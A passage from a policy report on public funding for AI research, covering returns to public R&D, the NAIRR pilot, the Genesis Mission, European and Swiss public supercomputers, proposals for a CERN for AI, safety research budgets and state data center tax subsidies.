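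The December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper estimates the return at 140 to 210 percent, which means that adding $1 to the country's stock of public research raises output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year. An earlier version estimated 150 to 300 percent. Even the lower range is much higher than the return on most investments, but the estimate relies on a limited number of large budget changes, many of them decades old. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect on productivity from defense research, perhaps because, as ITIF (2024) explains, the public often has to wait for military inventions.

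In a 2019 article, Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's funding rules sometimes give one area of research more money than another even when the proposals are about equally good. The study used these differences to separate the effect of the money from the promise of the research. An extra $10 million of grants led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Many of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, which supports Nelson's point about surprises.

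Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested whether public money replaces private research, using data on industries in wealthy countries and on French companies. They isolated the effect of government funding by using changes in defense budgets, which often occur for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5 percent. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money did not just raise salaries.

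That study also found that the additional private research raised productivity, which seems to conflict with Fieldhouse and Mertens' result for defense. The results may differ because Moretti and colleagues could compare many industries and countries, while a modest effect of US defense research might be too small to detect in figures for the whole economy. The evidence that civilian research raises productivity is therefore stronger than the evidence that defense research does.

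### Higher wages, political choices and gains for large companies

Public funding can raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that most research spending goes to salaries, and that the number of scientists cannot grow quickly. If a 10 percent larger budget raises pay by 4 percent, it buys only about 6 percent more research. Private laboratories must then also raise pay, so they may do less research. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignored this effect could overstate the benefits of government research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

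The federal government is now a small buyer of AI researchers' time and of chips, so an extra $1 billion of grants would hardly affect the price of either in a market where companies spend hundreds of billions. The same money could raise wages more in a small specialty, such as testing whether models can help build weapons, where few people have the necessary skills. Grants that train students would ease the shortage, but only after several years.

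A more serious objection is that politics can influence which projects get money. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), Congress directed $405 million in 2026 to projects chosen by legislators, about a third of the main research account at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. These projects may be useful, but they do not have to compete with better proposals.

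The president has also gained more influence over grants. An August 2025 executive order requires senior political appointees to review them, and in April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members of the board that governs the NSF, a major funder of university research. A proposed rule would let appointees, not scientific reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios defended the change by saying too few proposals now aim for groundbreaking ideas. Reviewers can be too cautious, but giving appointees the final decision would also make it easier for them to favor allies or avoid research that might embarrass the government.

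Large companies may gain the most from public AI research, because they have the computers and customers to use a new method quickly. Public grants also pay to train many of the people they hire. But smaller companies can benefit too if researchers publish their findings. The economist Arnaud Dyèvre found in 2024 that publicly funded research raised productivity more at small US companies than at large ones. Large companies can still profit from published research, but publication makes it harder for them to shut others out.

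### Do the estimates carry over to AI?

The NIH estimate is hard to apply to AI because public and private research overlap more there than in medicine. In medicine, public agencies fund much of the basic biology, and companies use it to develop drugs they can patent. In AI, companies do much of the basic research, and academics often study models that companies built, so a public grant is more likely to duplicate private work. AI methods can also become obsolete within a few years, which leaves less time to benefit from a discovery.

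AI companies have benefited greatly from public research. Universities developed many of the ideas behind modern AI. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive that scientists had spent decades building. However, these successes do not show how often similar projects failed.

The estimated returns to public research in general are high enough that AI research could be less productive than average and still be worth funding. If its return were a third of Fieldhouse and Mertens' lower figure, it would still be about 47 percent. But this assumes the grants pay for additional research. If companies would have done the work anyway, the return could be close to zero. The estimates also measure productivity and patents, so they would leave out most of the value of preventing an accident.

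Together, these studies make a good case for broad public funding of science but a weaker one for a large AI program. The case for such a program depends on whether it pays for work that companies neglect.

### The gap between universities and companies

Universities can no longer build models at the scale companies can. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that pace, a university computer able to train a notable model today would be about 150 times too small in three years.

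Academics still publish most of the research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies or other industry institutions. Academic institutions averaged about eight papers each and industry institutions about nine, but Google and Microsoft published more than any university. Paper counts are weak evidence of who can study the most capable models.

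Many researchers have moved to companies, which offer higher pay and better computers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies can put this talent to use, but its move leaves fewer people to teach students or check companies' claims. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI papers posted from 2021 to early 2025, found that university and company researchers also work together less than would be expected from their numbers.

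The government could not close this gap at a reasonable cost. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, nearly twice the entire federal AI research budget. But researchers do not need equal resources to do valuable work. Studying why a model makes a certain mistake may require access to that model and a modest number of chips, not the computing needed to train a new one. Shared programs such as NAIRR aim to supply some of that access.

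### Which research do companies neglect?

Markets undervalue some kinds of research, such as checking other people's results. A scientist who repeats an experiment and finds an error helps everyone in the field but has little to sell. Companies also have reasons to keep their data and training methods secret. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI breakthroughs increasingly depend on data and computing that universities cannot get on comparable terms. This makes results harder to check, though it does not show how much checking governments should fund.

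Independent evaluation has a similar problem. A reliable test of a frontier model helps the model's customers, regulators and the public, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it. The developer can pay, but that creates the same conflict of interest as in the Illinois audits. The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to about $28 million, according to NIST (2026). The request includes $5 million to study frontier models and publish evaluations of them. That money would help only if officials let CAISI publish its findings.

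Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research, since customers do not want a product that ignores instructions. They have less reason to prevent harm to strangers. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce the expected damage from accidents by $200 million, but only $30 million of that damage would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost sales. The developer would lose money on the project even though society would benefit. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports signs that industry's dominance is already affecting which safety questions researchers study, but these signs do not measure how much research is missing. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which could speed up a race between developers.

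Some uses of AI could do a lot of good without attracting paying customers. For example, a tool to diagnose a disease found mainly among poor people may never earn a profit, even though medicine as a whole attracts substantial private investment. Investors put $11.8 billion into medical and health care AI in 2025 and another $10.6 billion into pharmaceutical AI. Educational technology received only $1.4 billion, compared with $143 billion for the category that includes AI infrastructure and models. Low investment does not prove that a field deserves public money, since investors may doubt that the tools work.

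Federal grants reach different places than private investment does. California received 76 percent of private US AI investment in 2025, but only about 15 percent of federal AI grant money awarded from 2013 through 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services and the NSF provided most of the grant money in 2024, and much of it therefore went to health and academic science.

### The latest federal science budgets

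The administration has proposed large cuts to the agencies that fund academic research. Its 2027 request would give the NSF $3.96 billion, down 55 percent from the $8.75 billion that Congress provided for 2026. The NSF estimates that it would then fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent. In 2021, the agency's director told Congress that it could already fund only half of the proposals that deserved support.

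Congress may again reject the administration's proposed research cuts. The administration requested only $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2026, and Congress provided more than twice as much, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The 2026 request also included $2.8 billion for AI research across all agencies, a third less than in 2025, though actual spending may be higher because Congress rejected the NSF cuts.

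AI would fare better than most subjects under the 2027 budget request. GovExec (2026) reports that the request largely spares AI from cuts and includes $1.2 billion for it at the Energy Department. But the NSF would have $655 million for AI, less than in 2025. In July 2026, Kratsios announced $5 billion to promote AI in science, drawn from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. That money will pay for data, facilities and the use of AI to make discoveries in other fields, so not all of it should count as funding for research on AI itself. If agencies take it from existing budgets, other research will shrink.

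Protecting AI funding while cutting the rest of science could also hurt AI, which depends on mathematics, statistics and trained students. In an example from CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, atomic physics research supported by the NSF and NIST led to the atomic clock, which later made GPS possible. An agency that had funded only navigation research might have missed that work.

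## How do public computing programs work, and what have they delivered?

Public computing programs give researchers time on AI chips that they could not afford to buy or rent. The main US program, NAIRR, has given about 900 research teams and educators access to computers and credits that federal agencies and companies contribute. European governments have bought larger machines of their own. Most of these machines are too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they are large enough for much AI research. There is little evidence on how much research would not have happened without these programs.

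### From application to computing time

One organization may pay for a public machine, another may own it, and a third may decide who uses it. The NSF coordinates NAIRR, national laboratories and universities run many of its supercomputers, and companies donate cloud computing or access to their models. Researchers don't pay for computing time, but they need other money for salaries, usually from a grant.

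The NAIRR pilot is open to US-based researchers and educators at universities, nonprofits, government agencies and start-ups, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Granted, a company that lists funding opportunities, says small businesses need a federal grant. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) adds that an institution's size and funding source do not matter. Teachers can also apply, for example to let students train models in class.

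Applicants usually request GPU-hours, each of which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model 20 times, using eight chips for 48 hours each time, needs 7,680 GPU-hours. Reviewers consider whether the project is worthwhile and the estimate is realistic. NAIRR normally decides by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th, and awards last 12 months. According to Granted, all results must be open and publishable, so a start-up can't use the program to develop a secret product.

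Because computing time is free, applicants have a reason to request more than they need, and popular machines fill up. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the program moves a good proposal to another machine if the requested one is full and another has capacity. A program can also award fewer hours, make applicants wait, or reject them. Charging for time would shorten the queue, but it would favor well-funded laboratories, which need public machines least.

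### NAIRR's plan and its pilot

In January 2023, a federal task force published a plan for NAIRR that would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. The task force wanted to spend $750 million on these resources every two years so that the program would keep getting new hardware. Most of the rest would have paid an organization to run the program.

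Congress did not provide that money, so in January 2024 the NSF began a much smaller pilot that relied on contributions. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. According to the NSF, Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2.50 an hour, a plausible rental price, that donation would be worth $2.5 million.

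Demand exceeded supply from the start. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first open call drew more than 150 requests. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first winners that May, with projects on subjects including deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. Fewer than one applicant in four therefore received time in the first round, though others may have received it later.

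Applicants' odds of approval then improved. By around the start of its second year, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. Reviewers had yet to decide some of the rest, so the refusal rate was probably below 40 percent.

In September 2025, NSF counted over 400 research teams, with 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits contributing. A year later, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the total at about 900 teams and educators across all 50 states. Because that total includes educators, research use may not have doubled.

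### Is NAIRR permanent?

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF kept it going. On September 1, 2026, the agency announced $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centers will build a single national portal, help users and coordinate the organizations that supply computing.

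The NSF's award for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) covers operations and coordination, but not research or buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) therefore overstates what the award does. The NSF has committed to funding staff for five years, but the supply of chips still depends on annual budgets and donors.

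The proposed CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. On the same day, the committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by September. A Senate version would give the NSF a year to establish NAIRR, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. Both versions will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

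A committee vote, even a unanimous one, does not provide funding. A University of Colorado summary of the 2026 appropriations lists $30 million for NAIRR. The task force's plan would have cost an average of $433 million a year, about 14 times as much.

The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) promises to take NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" but would cut the agency's total AI funding by about a third from its 2025 level. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the deepest cuts and proposed $7 billion for NSF, a fifth less than in 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

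Until Congress agrees, a stopgap law keeps agencies running at 2026 rates through December 11 and bars most new programs (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026). At that rate, NAIRR would get about $6 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year, which is enough to continue operating but not to order a large new computer.

### The Genesis Mission

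In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The department plans a platform that combines datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. NAIRR lets researchers propose their own topics, while Genesis directs much of its money to challenges the department has chosen.

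The department announced $320 million for Genesis in December 2025. It then invited teams to compete for another $293 million to work on Genesis challenges, FedScoop reported. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money comes from the department's regular annual budget, so federal research spending increased by less than these sums.

According to the Department of Energy, the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI at the department in 2027 to pay for supercomputers, and Congress provided nothing for that purpose in 2026. The money would support seven machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories and would come from funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That averages about $171 million per machine.

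The same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that most of the office's research divisions would lose money. The department would gain computers worth about as much as the research funding it lost, which is a poor trade if the researchers who would have used them lose their grants.

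The department also shares machines with companies, which put up some of the money and receive part of the computing time. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Such partnerships get the government more chips for its money, but scientists have to share the machines with commercial users.

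### New York's machine and California's plan

New York has the most developed state program. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Empire AI consortium in January 2024, and the state committed $275 million to it over ten years. Universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation, promised more than $125 million. The legislature added $90 million in 2025. The consortium put its computers at the University at Buffalo, and researchers at its member institutions share them.

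Empire AI began quickly by starting with a small machine, Alpha, which had only 96 H100 chips and was working by the end of 2024. The consortium then ordered Beta, with 288 newer Blackwell chips. But membership limits who benefits, so a professor at a small New York college outside the consortium may have a better chance of getting computing time from NAIRR.

California chose a more ambitious design but did not fund it. SB 53 calls for a consortium to plan CalCompute, including a cloud platform that the state or a public university would own outright, and to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. This provision takes effect only if legislators appropriate money for it, while the law's rules for companies cost the state much less to adopt. Legislators had appropriated no money for CalCompute when Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and the state does not appear to have built the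 platform since.

### Britain, the European Union and Switzerland

European governments have spent more on machines they own. The table compares three of the largest that were running by the end of 2025.

| | Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | JUPITER, European Union | Alps, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Bristol | Jülich, Germany | Lugano |
| AI chips | 5,448 | About 24,000 | 10,752 |
| Cost | £225 million | €500 million, including six years of operation | About 100 million Swiss francs |
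| Main users | Academic and government researchers, small companies | Researchers and companies across Europe | Universities and research institutes |
| Full opening | July 2025 | September 2025 | September 2024 |

Isambard-AI is the largest part of Britain's AI Research Resource, which also includes a machine in Cambridge called Dawn. In January 2025 the government said it would expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. Such plans can easily change. The Conservative government promised Edinburgh a very large supercomputer in 2023, but Labour canceled it in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

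The European Union funds its computing program with national and EU money. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which are existing or planned supercomputing centers with staff who help companies and researchers build AI systems. European start-ups and small companies can get computing time for free, which makes the program partly an industrial subsidy.

In February 2025 the EU also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors would pay much of the cost and expect a return, so the gigafactories would have to sell a large share of their capacity. That makes them more like subsidized commercial data centers than like NAIRR.

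In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a large open language model built on the country's supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights. The developers published the weights, training methods and code, along with enough detail about the data for others to reconstruct it, which companies rarely do. Training the larger version took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the frontier threshold.

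### How long would a public machine need to train a frontier model?

The training time depends on how many chips the machine has, how fast each one is, and how much of that speed the training uses. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Together they could perform about 5.4 × 10^18 operations per second.

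No large training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data, exchange results and break down. The Swiss team used about 6 million GPU-hours for the larger Apertus model, which implies about 32 percent of peak speed. At a slightly more generous 35 percent, Isambard-AI would perform 1.9 × 10^18 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (1.9 × 10^18) ≈ 53 million seconds ≈ 614 days

Britain would therefore have to give one project exclusive use of its best AI machine for 20 months. The result would probably be out of date before it was finished. The leading developers also use more computing power than the threshold.

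Under the same assumption, Alps would need about 10 months and JUPITER about four and a half. Empire AI's Alpha would need 95 years. Granted puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, without giving the numerical precision. If that figure is comparable, all of NAIRR's machines working together would need almost two and a half years. In practice they could not work together, because they are in different places and the connections between them are far too slow.

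Among the largest planned machines, a European gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as Isambard-AI's would need only 33 days, and Solstice, whose chips are faster, would need about two weeks. Governments can therefore build machines big enough to train frontier models if they spend billions of dollars or share the cost with companies.

Research on AI usually needs far less computing power than training an enormous model. Training a small language model with one billion parameters on 100 billion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. A team with 1 percent of Isambard-AI, about 54 chips, could train one in nine hours and repeat the process hundreds of times a year, changing one thing each time. Experiments like these can show how a model's training data affects its behavior, which is hard to learn from a single enormous model.

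Voltage Park's donation of one million H100 hours illustrates the same difference. It would provide just over 1 percent of the computing needed to reach the frontier threshold, or let 170 teams use eight chips each for a month.

More chips do not let outside researchers examine how frontier models work inside, because companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders can still usually send these models questions. NAIRR users can study open models in detail, and some get credits to query commercial ones, but what they learn about the most capable systems depends on what access the developers allow.

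### What results can the programs show?

Most reports on these programs count users, projects and events. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that more than 600 people attended the program's annual meeting in March 2026. It also describes a project that tested whether AI can untie knots. The models did well on simple knots but worse on more complex ones, and the team presented its results at a leading AI conference.

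That is useful research on the limits of AI, but one success is weak evidence about a program with hundreds of projects. Some teams would have managed without the program, perhaps by using a smaller model or paying for cloud time from a grant. Counting every paper by NAIRR users as a benefit would include work they would have done anyway.

No independent evaluation of NAIRR's effect on research appears to exist. The NSF could produce one fairly cheaply because reviewers already judge the applications. It could compare teams that barely won computing time with teams that barely missed, counting the papers they published, the software they released and how often other researchers used that software. If the two groups did equally well, the program would be giving time to people who did not need it. The operations center could also publish the number of refusals and the total hours requested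 to show how large the shortage is.

Apertus is a more concrete result, because anyone can download it and few other institutions could have made it. But it was less capable than the best commercial models when it came out. Its value depends on how many people use it or learn from its published methods.

Computing time also does little without people, and a team that loses its grant may have nobody to use it. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NSF began canceling many grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, a subject NAIRR had supported in its first round.

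### Slow purchases, old chips and powerful suppliers

Governments often buy computers too slowly for a field where chips improve every year or two. NAIRR's first projects could use Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer from 2018. Its chips had about an eighth of the H100's peak speed for AI work, and the laboratory shut it down in November 2024, six months after the first awards. The NSF's next large machine, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, is still under construction, and the agency wants $81 million for it in 2027.

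Public computing programs can avoid delays. Britain announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 and opened the full machine less than two years later, partly by putting the computers in prefabricated modules instead of waiting for a conventional building. Old chips are still useful for teaching students and running small experiments, though they are a poor choice for studying large models.

Renting avoids the wait and leaves the risk of obsolescence with the cloud company. Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and building, costs $40,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run. The five-year total of $65,000 would rent 26,000 hours at $2.50 an hour, so owning is cheaper if researchers keep the chip busy more than 59 percent of the time, which a program with a long queue can easily do. But if competition and newer chips cut the average rental price to $1.50, the break-even point rises to 99 percent.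 Governments that expect prices to fall quickly should therefore rent more, or buy in stages as the NAIRR task force proposed.

Governments that own their machines still depend on large companies. Isambard-AI, JUPITER, Alps and both Empire AI machines all use Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's prices and delivery dates affect them. Researchers often want those chips because most AI software runs well on them. Buying some chips from competitors, as Britain did with Intel chips for Dawn, gives a government more bargaining power, but researchers may have to spend time adapting their code.

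NAIRR depends on companies more directly because it relies on their donations. Critics such as the AI Now Institute warned as early as 2021 that a national resource built on commercial clouds could strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. Students who use donated cloud credits learn on the donor's products, and a donor can stop giving. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a donor's model may also worry about losing access. Congress could reduce this dependence by paying for the computing itself, but $30 million a year would rent only about 12 million GPU-hours at $2.50 per hour, enough to keep fewer than 1,400 chips running continuously.

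## Should public money pay for frontier models, safety research or private data centers?

Safety research and testing have the best claim to public money, because they cost little and companies neglect much of the work. A publicly built frontier model could serve science and public agencies in ways that companies do not, but it would cost tens of billions of dollars and might speed up an international race. The case for subsidizing private data centers is the weakest, since companies have been eager to build them anyway.

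| | Public frontier model | Safety research and testing | Help for private builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A capable model under public control | Finding and reducing dangers that companies neglect | More data centers and chip factories at home |
| Example of the cost | €30–35 billion over three years | $10 million a year for CAISI | $928 million in one year in Virginia |
| Who gains most | Scientists, public agencies and start-ups | The public, and developers that use the results | Data center owners, and counties that tax them |
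| Main risk | A model that is soon out of date, or too much power for the state | Research that also makes models more capable | Paying for projects that would have gone ahead anyway |

### A CERN, a Manhattan Project or a public option

The most detailed European proposal, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, calls for an institution that would try several approaches to making AI trustworthy, with €30–35 billion over three years to give it competitive computing power. It is named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that mostly European countries fund jointly. A follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), bases the institution's design on the US defense research agency ARPA, where program managers choose projects and can end the ones that fail.

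That works out to more than €10 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's annual budget. Yet Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend the whole three-year sum on capital investment in less than three weeks. A European laboratory could afford very large experiments but could not outspend the leading companies. It would have to do something different, which is why its backers stress trustworthiness.

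European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the idea of a CERN for AI, but the €20 billion she pledged in February 2025 is going mainly to computing centers. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quotes Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing center, as saying the EU should make the most of its existing supercomputing partnership "instead of reinventing the wheel". His objection is good if researchers mainly lack chips, but weaker if they lack a single team with a common goal, because shared supercomputers divide their time among hundreds of unrelated projects.

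The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Countries would train frontier models together in one worldwide project, while a separate agency checked that nobody was training them elsewhere. Only countries that accepted the checks could import large numbers of AI chips. The plan could slow the race between countries instead of adding another competitor, but it would work only if both the United States and China joined.

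The US proposal with the most official standing comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. The commission did not name a budget. The research group Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a program spending the same share of national income as Apollo did at its peak would cost about $244 billion a year.

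Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they expected China to see it as a bid for permanent military dominance and respond with sabotage or a rival project. Supporters can answer that American and Chinese companies are already racing, and that a government could guard a model's weights better than a company can. But a secret project would also give the agencies that run the military and the police sole control of a very powerful system, while courts and most members of Congress would know little about it. Today those agencies have to buy their models from companies, which can refuse some uses.

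In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for a public option that would compete with private models instead of replacing them. The government would own and operate data centers and models so that it does not depend on a few contractors. A public model could be useful without being the best in the world. For example, a court summarizing confidential files may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs on government computers and that outsiders can inspect.

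### What Apertus shows about the cost

Switzerland's Apertus comes closest to a working public option. According to Swisscom (2025), the board that oversees the country's federal technology institutes provides most of the funding, and partners such as Swisscom, a telecommunications company, also contribute. Its developers released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists step-by-step reasoning, longer inputs and the ability to work with more than text among the main changes. Public AI runs the model on its own service, so people without AI chips can use it.

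Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reports that some early users called the first version "unusable", but that people downloaded it four million times within a year. Downloads overstate use, since one developer may download a model many times and never build anything with it. The new version has narrowed the gap with its competitors but remains weak on some important tasks.

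The larger version of Apertus took 6 million chip-hours to train, which would cost only $15 million at $2.50 an hour. At the same price and efficiency, a training run at the frontier threshold would cost about $225 million, less than 1 percent of the proposed budget for a CERN for AI. Most of that budget would have to go to failed experiments, staff, much larger training runs, and new models every year, because a government that paid for only one frontier model would soon own an outdated one.

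A cheaper choice is to fund open models below the frontier. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI $152 million, about half from each, to build open models for scientists.

Publishing the weights of public models becomes more dangerous as the models improve. If a government published the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it could never take them back, and users could train away the safeguards. Keeping the weights secret would remove much of the project's value to science. As a compromise, the government could give vetted researchers access to the weights on its own computers, much as statistical agencies let economists study confidential tax records.

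### How much governments spend on safety

Public budgets for AI safety are tiny compared with those for building AI. The table below shows the US figures for 2026 from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money.

| Program | Budget |
|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million in 2026 |
| All AI research and measurement at NIST, including CAISI | $55 million in 2026 |
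| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year |
| Safeguarded AI, run by the British research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years |
| The Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | £27 million, partly from companies and charities |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million from 2023, partly from a charity |

The administration's 2027 request would more than double CAISI's budget. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (NIST, 2026) shows that the request would also cut laboratory programs at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by about $115 million, to $729 million. CAISI could lose colleagues in cybersecurity and measurement whose help it needs.

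Companies rarely say what they spend on safety, and their promises are hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded it, that the team had never received close to that share. If only 2 percent of the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025 went to safety, that would be $160 million, 16 times CAISI's budget.

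Public money is still worth spending on safety research because it can fund work that is independent of AI companies. A company's own safety team may do excellent work, but the company decides what to publish and whether to delay a release. Government testers have no product to sell, but they can face political pressure instead, as CAISI's reported trouble publishing its results shows. Britain's Alignment Project accepts money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which increases its budget but gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

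### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research has made AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. They hoped the technique would help AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made ChatGPT possible. Public funding for such work may give developers free product research and leave less time to solve harder safety problems.

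Defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to find the technique anyway, so the early research probably brought ChatGPT's release forward only slightly. This is plausible, but nobody can test it. It also weakens the case for public funding, because if companies would soon have done the work, the government did not need to pay for it.

Safety projects differ greatly in how much they help developers build stronger models. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, protecting its weights from theft, and finding ways to verify that another country is keeping a promise not to train a frontier model all add little to a model's abilities. Funders can favor this kind of work and ask applicants to estimate how much a project would advance capabilities.

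Funders can also be careful about how they measure success. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with models' general abilities. A grant program that rewarded high scores on those tests could end up paying for general capability gains labeled as safety research. This risk is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but not to leave testing and verification to the developers.

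### Tax exemptions, land and loans

State tax exemptions are the largest regular subsidy for data centers, and more than 30 states offer them. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million in sales tax in fiscal year 2023, according to a 2024 study by the legislature's audit commission. The study found that a typical data center employs about 50 people once it is running, though around 1,500 may work on the site at the peak of construction.

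In the earlier example of a data center with $800 million of equipment, a 6 percent exemption would cost $48 million, or $960,000 for each of 50 permanent jobs. Real deals can cost more. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, examined 11 large data center deals in 2016 and found an average cost of $1.95 million per job.

These figures leave out construction work, suppliers' jobs and local taxes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers provide close to a third of local revenue, so the county can gain even when the state loses. But the audit commission estimated that Virginia recovered only about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it gave up.

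The commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But most of those data centers would presumably have gone to another state, so the country gained little from Virginia's spending. Each state has a reason to offer an exemption because the others do. Congress or an agreement among the states could end this competition, and companies would still have to build data centers somewhere.

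Federal help has mostly taken other forms. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers and power plants. Leasing federal land can earn money for taxpayers if the government charges a market price. In November 2025 the department also lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power, so the loan helps the AI industry without going to an AI company.

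There is a stronger case for subsidizing chip factories than data centers. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. A war or blockade there would hurt the entire US economy, but a company choosing a chip supplier has little reason to consider that wider harm. A subsidy that brings a data center to Virginia instead of Ohio doesn't reduce any comparable risk.

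### Who pays if the boom ends?

A loan guarantee looks free when the government signs it. Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion data center. Without a guarantee, lenders will provide $6 billion at 8 percent interest, and the owners must put in $4 billion. With one, lenders provide $8 billion at 5 percent, and the owners put in $2 billion. If demand then collapses and the data center is worth only $5 billion, the $5 billion loss falls on different people:

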